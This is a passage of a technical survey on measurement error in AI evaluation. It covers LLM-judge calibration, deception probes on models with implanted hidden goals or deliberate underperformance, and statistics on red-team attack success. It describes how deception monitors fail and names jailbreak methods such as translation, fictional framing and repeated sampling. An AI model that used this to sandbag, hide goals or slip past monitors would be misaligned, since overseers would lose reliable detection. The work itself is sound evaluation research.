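A random third of the questions were used for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a new one with no labelling budget. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. All differences in the table are Gemma 3 minus Qwen.

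| Subject | True difference in accuracy | Judge | ΔJ (95% interval) | Raw | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +0.048 | Mistral Large | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| Biology | +0.048 | Gemma 4 31B | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) | −0.115 | −0.218 | +0.137 |
| Mathematics | +0.003 | Mistral Large | −0.119 (−0.253 to +0.016) | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
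| Mathematics | +0.003 | Gemma 4 31B | −0.030 (−0.140 to +0.082) | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 |
| Law | +0.026 | Mistral Large | −0.042 (−0.152 to +0.071) | +0.025 | +0.126 | +0.011 |
| Law | +0.026 | Gemma 4 31B | −0.094 (−0.212 to +0.026) | −0.040 | −0.081 | +0.010 |
| Engineering | +0.012 | Mistral Large | −0.104 (−0.245 to +0.038) | +0.093 | +0.208 | +0.044 |
| Engineering | +0.012 | Gemma 4 31B | −0.062 (−0.176 to +0.047) | +0.012 | +0.029 | +0.055 |

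In all eight comparisons, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the true difference than the raw scores did. The eight comparisons are not independent, because both judges graded the same answers.

In biology, the worst case, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw scores favoured Qwen. The shared correction with Mistral Large more than doubled this false lead, and its 95% interval, −0.493 to −0.194, excluded zero. The main cause was that the judges' sensitivity differed between the two models. Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers but no more than 3% of Qwen's. Gemma 4 did this despite being from the same family as Gemma 3, so judges favouring models from their own family can't explain the difference.

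Calibrating Rogan–Gladen on each model's own answers did not fix the biology comparison. With Mistral Large, it estimated the difference at −0.002, with an interval from −0.635 to +0.528. PPI++ found the right direction but overstated the difference, and with Mistral Large its interval, +0.059 to +0.237, just missed the true value. Fiedler links this to the poor quality of the judges, but an unlucky split of the questions is probably a better explanation, since PPI++ is unbiased with any judge if the labels are a random sample. With such a weak judge, the PPI++ estimate for Gemma 3 was almost the plain average of the labels, about 0.81, compared with a true 0.77 on the test questions. The estimate for Qwen was too low.

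The warning signs were weaker in mathematics, where J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and both intervals for ΔJ included zero. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity were each 6 points lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen. According to the error formula, this mismatch lowered Gemma 3's corrected accuracy by 5.4 points, out of a total error of 7.3. Fiedler attributes the rest to sampling error in the calibration.

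The results for law and engineering show that a comparison of raw scores can be right by luck. In law, the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 3's accuracy at 0.72 and Qwen's at 0.70, but their true accuracies were 0.33 and 0.31. The two errors nearly cancelled, leaving a raw difference of 0.025 against a true difference of 0.026, so the judge would have looked excellent to someone who saw only the difference.

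### An untested reuse in a study of peer review

Researchers already share calibrations in published work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals to find out how often two reviewers of a paper raise the same criticism. This required comparing 65,704 pairs of criticisms, so they used GPT-5.4 as the judge and corrected its counts with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

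The researchers estimated the error rates from 164 labelled pairs, which gave a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. Of these pairs, 85 compared two AI criticisms and 79 compared an AI criticism with a human one. None compared two human criticisms, but the researchers applied the same rates to such pairs, which they call "a plausible but untested assumption".

| Criticisms from | Judged the same | After correction |
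|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| One human and one AI | 7.5% | 5.1% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% |

The correction hardly changes the AI figure but nearly halves the human one, which raises the ratio between them from about three and a half to six. At such low rates, the result depends heavily on specificity. The corrected human figure would be 1.2% if the judge's specificity on human pairs were 0.95, and 5.8% if it were 0.99. The published interval, 0 to 7.7%, allows for sampling error in the specificity but not for the possibility that specificity differs on human pairs.

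The labelled pairs may also have been unusually hard to classify. Of the 94 pairs labelled as different criticisms, 27 (29%) concerned the same part of the paper, which probably makes them easy to confuse. Only about 9% of the human pairs that the judge classed as different concerned the same part. Specificity on human pairs could therefore be higher than 0.968, which would put the true figure closer to the raw 6%. The finding that AI reviewers repeat each other more than humans do holds either way, but the sixfold ratio is much less certain. A random sample of human pairs with trusted labels would measure specificity efficiently, since nearly all of them would be negatives.

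### Checks before reusing a calibration

Checking for impossible corrected scores requires no new labels, but it detects only large mismatches. It would miss Model B's misleading reading of 0.70, which is well within the possible range of 0.20 to 0.90.

Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from each model and reporting J for each, along with ΔJ and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to share one calibration across models. Sharing requires an interval that includes zero, but that alone is not enough. In the exam test, six of the eight intervals for ΔJ included zero, and in four of those the shared correction's interval still did not contain the true difference.

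One reason is that ΔJ adds the changes in sensitivity and specificity. If one rises while the other falls, the changes cancel in ΔJ but reinforce each other in the error formula. The two systems with readings of 0.46 and 0.60, for example, have a ΔJ of exactly zero. Evaluators should therefore compare q1 and q0 separately. This would have exposed two of the four failures that ΔJ missed. Both were with Mistral Large, where sensitivity differed in mathematics and specificity differed in engineering. In the other two, the intervals for both differences included zero.

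Small samples are the other reason. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates, from 20% to 30%, takes about 292 true negatives in each group. By the same method, detecting a 5-point difference around 20% takes roughly 1,000. For the judge with J = 0.70, a 5-point difference in specificity shifts a model's corrected score by almost 3 points if the model is right 60% of the time. That shift is enough to create or hide a small lead.

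When an instrument's error rates differ between groups, epidemiologists call the problem *differential misclassification*. Crayton studied groups defined by prompts instead of models, but the same algebra applies. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists under six prompt conditions, and an automatic scorer marked unsupported claims. The scorer's F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged responses that are truly positive, was 0.916 over 288 responses. But its false-positive rate ranged from 1 in 38 under one condition to 7 in 21 under another. With so few negatives, a statistical test could not rule out that the true rates were equal.

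A more direct check is to measure the same comparison twice on the same items, once with the judge and once with trusted reference labels. Crayton did this for 300 matched pairs of responses. When scored by the judge, a follow-up message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. With the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The judge had overstated the effect by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. This check shows the combined effect of all the judge's errors on the comparison, including any that cancel out. But the result applies only to that comparison, and its accuracy depends on the labels, which in this case came from another language model.

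If the cause of the mismatch is known, evaluators can calibrate by group instead of by model. In the example with long answers, they could correct model B's score using labels from A alone by estimating separate error rates for long and short answers. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the judge's error rates depend on features like length. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) develops a related method for biases related to position, length and model family, using *multicalibration*, which makes scores accurate on average within each of many overlapping groups. These methods can miss features that nobody measured and that can't be detected from the model's internal representation of the text. They also need enough labels in every group. If A has 100 labelled wrong answers, only about 17 are long, so the standard error of the specificity on long answers is about 12 points.

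Evaluators who want to share one calibration across models can calculate how large a difference in error rates would overturn their conclusion. If neither error rate differs between the models by more than d, the error formula gives a resulting bias of at most d/J. With J = 0.70 and a possible difference of 5 points, that bias could account for all of a corrected lead of less than 7 points, even without sampling error. Evaluators have to estimate d from earlier comparisons of similar models or from new labels.

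New labels remove much of the reason for sharing, because evaluators can use them directly in PPI++.

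## Linear probes: what they read and how to correct it

A linear probe classifies the tested model's activations instead of its words, so it could in principle flag a lie that reads exactly like an honest answer. Its yes-or-no output still has a sensitivity and a specificity, and both can change with the texts. Evaluators who use a judge can calibrate it separately for each model, but some sharing of calibration is almost unavoidable with a probe, because researchers fit it on one set of texts in order to use it on others.

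### Training a probe and setting its threshold

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) train deception probes using a recipe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) that doesn't need any recorded lies.

1. Take about 200 short statements of fact, some true and some false.
2. Present each statement to the model as its own reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once with "a deceptive person" instead.
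3. Record the activations at one layer, meaning one of the successive stages in which the model processes text. Average them over all tokens of the statement except the last five. Without its ending, "The blue whale is the..." is neither true nor false, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.
4. Use logistic regression to find the weights w and the constant b that best predict, from the averaged activations h, which instruction the model received.

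The fitted probe gives any new reply the score w·h + b, and 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability. Turning scores into verdicts requires a threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of the replies in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

Mistakes at this last step can greatly distort a probe's measured detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

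Many researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three lies score 9, 7 and 4, and three honest replies score 6, 3 and 2. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A threshold of 5 catches two of the three lies and flags one honest reply.

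If every score is 5 points higher in a new setting, the AUC is still 0.89, but the old threshold flags all six replies and Youden's J falls to zero. A high AUC therefore means that a good threshold exists, but the threshold in use may not be a good one.

### High accuracy without the property

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Testing it on new examples reveals memorisation, but not shortcuts that work on both the training and test examples.

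In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by itself. Their probes read ELMo, an early language model, and predicted each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammatical information doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

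| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network's 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe is poor evidence of extra grammatical information in ELMo, because the network is much better at memorising. Comparing results by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

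The subtraction assumes that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. A small network learned the random tags with 69.6% accuracy from the trained GPT-2 but only 45.7% from the copy. For a linear probe, the figures were 48.8% and 35.8%. Training evidently makes it easier to tell which word the model is processing, which is the information the control task needs. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is too flexible or that the model represents individual words clearly.

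The two checks can also disagree about which method is best. Li and colleagues' own method trains a prefix to make GPT-2 name the part of speech itself. It was the least selective of their three methods, but it also learned the least from the reset copy, where it barely beat always guessing the most common tag. Selectivity is useful as a warning, but treating it as a corrected accuracy is unjustified.

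### Controls for position and surface differences

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that random tags suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Deception is a property of whole statements, so it needs a different control. One option is to identify a likely shortcut and build labels that only the shortcut can predict.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) examined position in the text as a possible confound in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They recorded a model's activations at each step of its written reasoning, copied them one at a time into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and noted whether the answer was now correct. A linear probe predicted this outcome from the activations with an average AUC of 0.84 across 25 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. But activations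 from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe that detected only position would also beat chance.

Their stricter control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but removes any other connection between activations and labels. Probes trained on the shuffled labels reached an AUC of only 0.55, so position explains little of the 0.84. The same check showed that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B failed on questions about causal judgement, where its AUC of 0.52 was hardly better than that of its controls.

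Differences between two sets of texts are harder to remove. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Such a probe compares the model's activations on the suspect questions with those on questions it can't have seen. If the second set is newer, it also differs in topic and style, and the probe will use those differences. Earlier work had shown that a classifier that reads only the texts can separate several such sets well. Running a text-only classifier is therefore a sensible first check on any probe.

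Braun corrects the pattern of probe accuracy across layers by subtracting the pattern found in a placebo comparison with a similar level of surface difference. This worked in simulations, but on real models the estimated correction varied between random splits of the data by 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance variation used to judge significance. The study's only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075 when the correction was treated as exact, and 0.0745 after Braun included the correction's uncertainty. The trade-off is the same as for a corrected judge score.

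### What can be read and what the model uses

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information can be read from the activations. Belinkov stresses that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success doesn't establish that the model uses the information. In a study Belinkov co-authored, probes could learn to predict a linguistic property even when the models had been trained on data in which that property was useless for the task.

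A probe can work as a monitor even if the model doesn't use the signal it reads, as long as that signal reliably correlates with lying. But a signal that is a by-product of lying in one situation may be absent when the model lies in another.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. Mehrafarin and Konstas prompted Llama for an immediate answer and rotated the activations at the prompt's last token towards a direction calculated from the same question's successful and failed activations. This raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, while rotating towards the average failed activations lowered it to 9%. These results show that the activations affect the answer. However, the model could not reach 85% unaided, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify the successful activations.

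A single direction averaged over all questions in a task left accuracy at 46%, even though the probe could read a signal those questions shared. So a probe can read a pattern common to many questions even when that pattern has no useful effect on the answers.

The probe's weights also don't reliably show where the information is, because some of them only cancel noise. For Llama, the cosine similarity between the weights and the actual difference between successful and failed activations was typically about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

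### Deception probes on unfamiliar deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the statements of fact, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the range of options in the experiment, which included only three of Gemma's layers. Still, treating "the deception probe" as a single instrument is a serious problem, because two probes with that name can measure different things if one sentence in their instructions is worded differently.

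The researchers conclude that the probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements, but some of the errors suggest that they detect something less specific. The standard probe flagged harmless fiction and a truthful reply from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, whose instructions favoured protecting the company's reputation. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the probe's AUC was 0.374, which means it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. It may have been reacting to a conflict between the reply and the assigned role.

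To look for something better, Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of instructions, including 16 about particular kinds of deception such as bluffing, concealment and hoaxes. They then compared probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

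The best universal probe gained only 0.032, compared with 0.108 for specialised probes. The larger figure is inflated, because choosing the highest of many scores favours those that were high by luck. But the gain is not entirely due to luck. When the researchers chose the best specialised probe on half of a dataset, it ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Knowing the type of deception in advance helped less reliably. On artificial datasets for the 16 types, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the top three in only 8.

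Probes trained and tested on examples from the same dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained this way can learn any surface difference between that dataset's honest and deceptive replies, so these scores don't prove that the probes detect deception itself.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, provide better evidence of a shared signal. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUC was 0.874 when the model denied insider trading after a follow-up question, 0.706 when it first reported on its trades, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed on a test.

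They then divided the activations into *principal components*, the directions in which the training activations varied most, and searched for a small set that made the probe transfer. With 8 to 15 components, a probe whose weights were fitted only to the role-playing data did nearly as well on the new datasets as one trained on those datasets. So there was a transferable signal, but ordinary training had mixed it with features specific to role-play.

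The search used labels from the new datasets, which an evaluator may not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried asking a language model to describe each component and rate how widely it would apply. Keeping the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. The method is promising, though they tested it with only one model and one training set. An evaluator still needs labelled examples from the intended setting to check whether it has worked.

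### When deception is rare

Even an excellent probe has trouble with a rare behaviour. Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which implies an AUC of at least 0.94. It monitors 10,000 responses, of which 10 (0.1%) are deceptive.

| | Responses | Flagged on average |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 10 | 9.5 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 |

About 109 responses are flagged, roughly 10 of them rightly. The raw rate of 1.09% is eleven times the true one.

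The prevalence formula used for judges recovers the true rate of deception on average, since (0.01094 − 0.01)/0.94 = 0.001. But if the false-positive rate is estimated from a test on 1,000 honest responses, its standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000) = 0.0031, about three times the true rate of deception. An evaluator who saw 13 false alarms in that test instead of the expected 10 would calculate a negative rate of deception.

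The evaluator would need about 45,000 honest responses to reduce this source of error to half the true rate. Even if the evaluator knew both error rates exactly, monitoring only 10,000 responses would leave the corrected rate with a standard error of 0.0011, slightly more than the true rate.

Having people check the 109 flagged responses is much more efficient. If they confirm 9 or 10, dividing that count by 10,000 and then by the sensitivity gives a rate of about 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points if the sensitivity is known. The false-positive rate no longer matters, because the reviewers remove the false alarms. If the sensitivity is unknown, the confirmed cases still give a lower limit on the rate in the sample.

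Without such a review, most of the estimated rate can be error from a threshold set on the wrong texts. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1% on ordinary replies but 2% on the monitored ones, perhaps because they include fiction. The probe then flags 2.09% of responses, and correcting this using the 1% figure gives an estimate of 1.2%, twelve times the true rate.

### Who can say that a model is deceiving?

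Human review works only if the reviewers can recognise deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack trustworthy labels for the most worrying kind, *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve an outcome. They give three other explanations for behaviour that looks like strategic deception.

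The first is reflex. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to assess loan applications with a reward that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor or just acquired a habit. To tell which, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

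The model may also be role-playing. In one MASK scenario, a secret service agent has to answer the President's question about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene that described the agent's posture and voice. MASK would count the agent's false assurance as dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher.

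A prompt can also change what a model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, but it nearly always dropped its MASK characters when asked to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues suspect that the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" a sincere mistake. Comparing that claim with Gemini's statements elsewhere would then wrongly label it a lie.

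These labeling errors carry over into the probe's measured error rates. If 30% of the supposed lies in a test set are role-play or sincere mistakes, a perfect detector of strategic deception will have a measured sensitivity of only 0.70. A probe that flags every unusual persona could appear better.

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find them all useful but incomplete. Researchers can look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, take labels from the model's written reasoning, or train a model to hold a hidden belief. They can also study agents whose actions may contradict their words, although natural behaviour has many possible explanations. Finally, they can train probes on simple deception and hope that the probes generalise. They may, but confirming it would require the missing examples.

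### Models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues combined the first three workarounds. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. They implanted seven hidden behaviours in Qwen models, producing 13 models in all. One model believes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. They kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

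The researchers had trained the models on such reasoning, so they also checked some of the beliefs indirectly. For example, they asked for a French translation whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the implanted belief in 60% of such cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

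The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

| Probe | Lies told on instruction | Lies instilled by training | Change in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.70 to 0.04 |
| Trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.30 |

With a J of 0.04, the prevalence formula would multiply any error in the reading by 25. But both probes had a median AUC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so they still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often. Part of the loss must come from the threshold, which the researchers set on ordinary Alpaca replies. Labelled examples from the new setting could recover that part.

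A language model that judged the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the lies. Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge that demonstrating a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can build verified tests only from lies that someone can already detect by at least one method.

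Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on several of the same models by changing the training data. Half of the 163,016 transcripts in their dataset contain a falsehood that contradicts something earlier in the same transcript, so the labels don't depend on what a particular model believes. Their main probe for this test, *axial*, is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens, so it isn't linear.

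They also correct each score for its context. After the model's reply, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?", answer it once with "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract one probe score from the other. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

They tested the probe on eight models with hidden goals, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. They asked each model about its real goal and about goals it didn't have. The probe's AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at mathematics.

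The median AUC of 0.908 is impressive for a probe trained without examples of hidden goals, but simply comparing the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" after the follow-up question did about as well, with a median of 0.913. The test also left out ambiguous cases, since the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the written reasoning and honest denials that the monitor didn't flag.

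One result counts against another possible explanation for the high figures, that the probe recognises topics from the model's fine-tuning instead of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to behave normally with free users. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, although the weights were identical. The researchers suggest that the model may adopt a persona for free users that doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, an auditor who posed as a free user would learn almost nothing about how the model treats business customers.

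Wrong labels may help explain the probe's failure on the mathematics model. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was probably right, because the model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it directly. They cite evidence from activation oracles, and the AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. But such an example also gives the probe something to compare the denial with, as in its training data. Cooney and colleagues had also found the belief more consistently in this model's reasoning than in the gender models'. The teams may disagree because one asked the model about itself while the other gave it mathematics problems. Without independent evidence of what the model believes when it denies the goal, nobody can tell how much the AUC of 0.63 reflects the probe's errors rather than wrong labels.

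## Red-team pipelines: false successes and missed failures

People can usually tell whether a model has complied with a harmful request more easily than whether it is deceiving someone, so trusted labels are easier to get for red teaming than for lie detection. But the attack success rate depends on all five parts of a red-team pipeline: a set of harmful requests, an attacker that rewrites them, the tested model, a judge, and a rule that combines several attempts at one request into a single success or failure. Even if the tested model stays the same, a fault or an arbitrary choice in any other part can change the rate.

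A weak attacker lowers the measured attack success rate because it misses failures that a better one would find. Software bugs can raise or lower it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a shared toolkit for these tests and attributes some of the disagreement between toolkits to bugs such as a wrong chat template, which gives the tested model its input in an unfamiliar format.

### Requests that break no rule

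Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods on eight models, using 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Even without an attack, and with only one response per request, the measured success rate ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, it was between 80% and 94%.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. Many of the ten are questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as write posts for a campaign, and don't include the details it would need. A model can answer yes, or ask for more information, without producing anything forbidden.

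Harmless requests in a red-team set can inflate the attack success rate, and correcting for the judge's errors does not fix this because the judge can be right that the model complied. If a fifth of the requests are harmless and a model answers all of those and refuses the rest, its attack success rate is 20% but its true rate of harmful compliance is zero. The remedy is to have people check the requests against the policy before the test. Even then, a higher rate for one category of harm than another may only mean that its requests were easier to fulfil, since developers of these sets rarely match the categories for difficulty.

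### One attempt or 392

Success rates can also differ because they measure different things. Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The first attack sampled eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, which gave 392 responses per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The second ran 500 optimisation steps on text to add to the request, but then sampled only one response.

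As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the first figure estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, and the second how often a single response does. If each response to a request succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^K.

With s = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 0.98, so an attack that works once in a hundred tries looks almost perfect by the first measure and almost useless by the second.

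Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request at each setting. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choice is), but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. For example, if 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 0.20 with either one attempt or 49. If instead every request succeeds on a fifth of attempts, the rate for one attempt is still 0.20, but nearly all the requests succeed at least once in 49. Raising the temperature moved the models from the first pattern towards the second.

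Repeating an unaltered request can work almost as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B unaltered, sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature, and got a success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 0.88 on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 0.6. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges. Some of the 160 requests are also harmless, so the 0.83 does not mean that the model will eventually comply with 83% of harmful requests. But the attacks' success rates included the same harmless requests, and an attack that can't clearly beat plain repetition has not been shown to add anything.

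Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B, one that sets the request in a fictional scenario and one that rewrites it repeatedly.

| Attack | Original limit | Success rate | New limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
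| Rewriting | 25 responses | 64% | 5 responses | 16% |

The new limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also reports a reversal against GPT-4.1-mini, which happens because some attacks gain more from extra attempts than others. It treats the success rate at each number of attempts as a separate quantity and offers a way to predict the rate for many attempts from results for a few.

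Both rates are valid, but the rate for one attempt applies to a user who gives up after a refusal, while the rate for hundreds applies to someone with a script that keeps trying. Evaluators should state which they mean, preferably by plotting the success rate against the number of attempts. They should also give the unaltered requests as many attempts as the attack.

### One attack, three judges

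Nguyen and colleagues also scored eight attacks with three judges. The simplest counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third is Qwen3-30B, instructed to check for refusal and rate how specific and convincing the response is. The table gives average success rates for three of the attacks over 50 requests to each of three models.

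| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Of the eight attacks, translation ranked first with two of the judges and last with the third. When the researchers read Vicuna's 50 selected responses to this attack, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, so these were clearly false successes. The results for the fictional scenario are harder to interpret, because the classifier and the Qwen3 judge may define success differently, and nobody labelled the responses. The 52.7% for persuasion also needs caution, because Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive versions of the requests and judged the results.

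Searching for harmful phrases can fail as badly as searching for refusals. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a pipeline that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It also gives typical pattern-matching scorers a sensitivity of about 0.9 and a false-positive rate of about 0.3. If 5% of attempts succeed, only about 14% of the successes such a scorer reports are real.

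Judges built on language models both miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. *Know Thy Judge* found that changing the style of the responses could raise a judge's false-negative rate on the same dataset by up to 24 percentage points.

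### How false successes accumulate

Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never complies, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the judge flags at least one of 100 responses to a request is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63.

The pipeline would report an attack success rate of 63% for a perfectly safe model. The table shows the rate it would report for other numbers of attempts and other judges.

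| Attempts per request | False-positive rate 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 392 | 32.4% | 98.1% | nearly 100% |

Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with error rates measured on single responses increases the error. If q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.99, a model whose true rate is zero gets a corrected rate of (0.634 + 0.99 − 1)/0.89 = 0.70. The correction fails because 0.634 is a share of *requests*, while the error rates describe *responses*. Over 100 attempts, this judge's specificity for a whole request is only 0.366. Using that figure makes the numerator zero, so the corrected rate equals the true rate.

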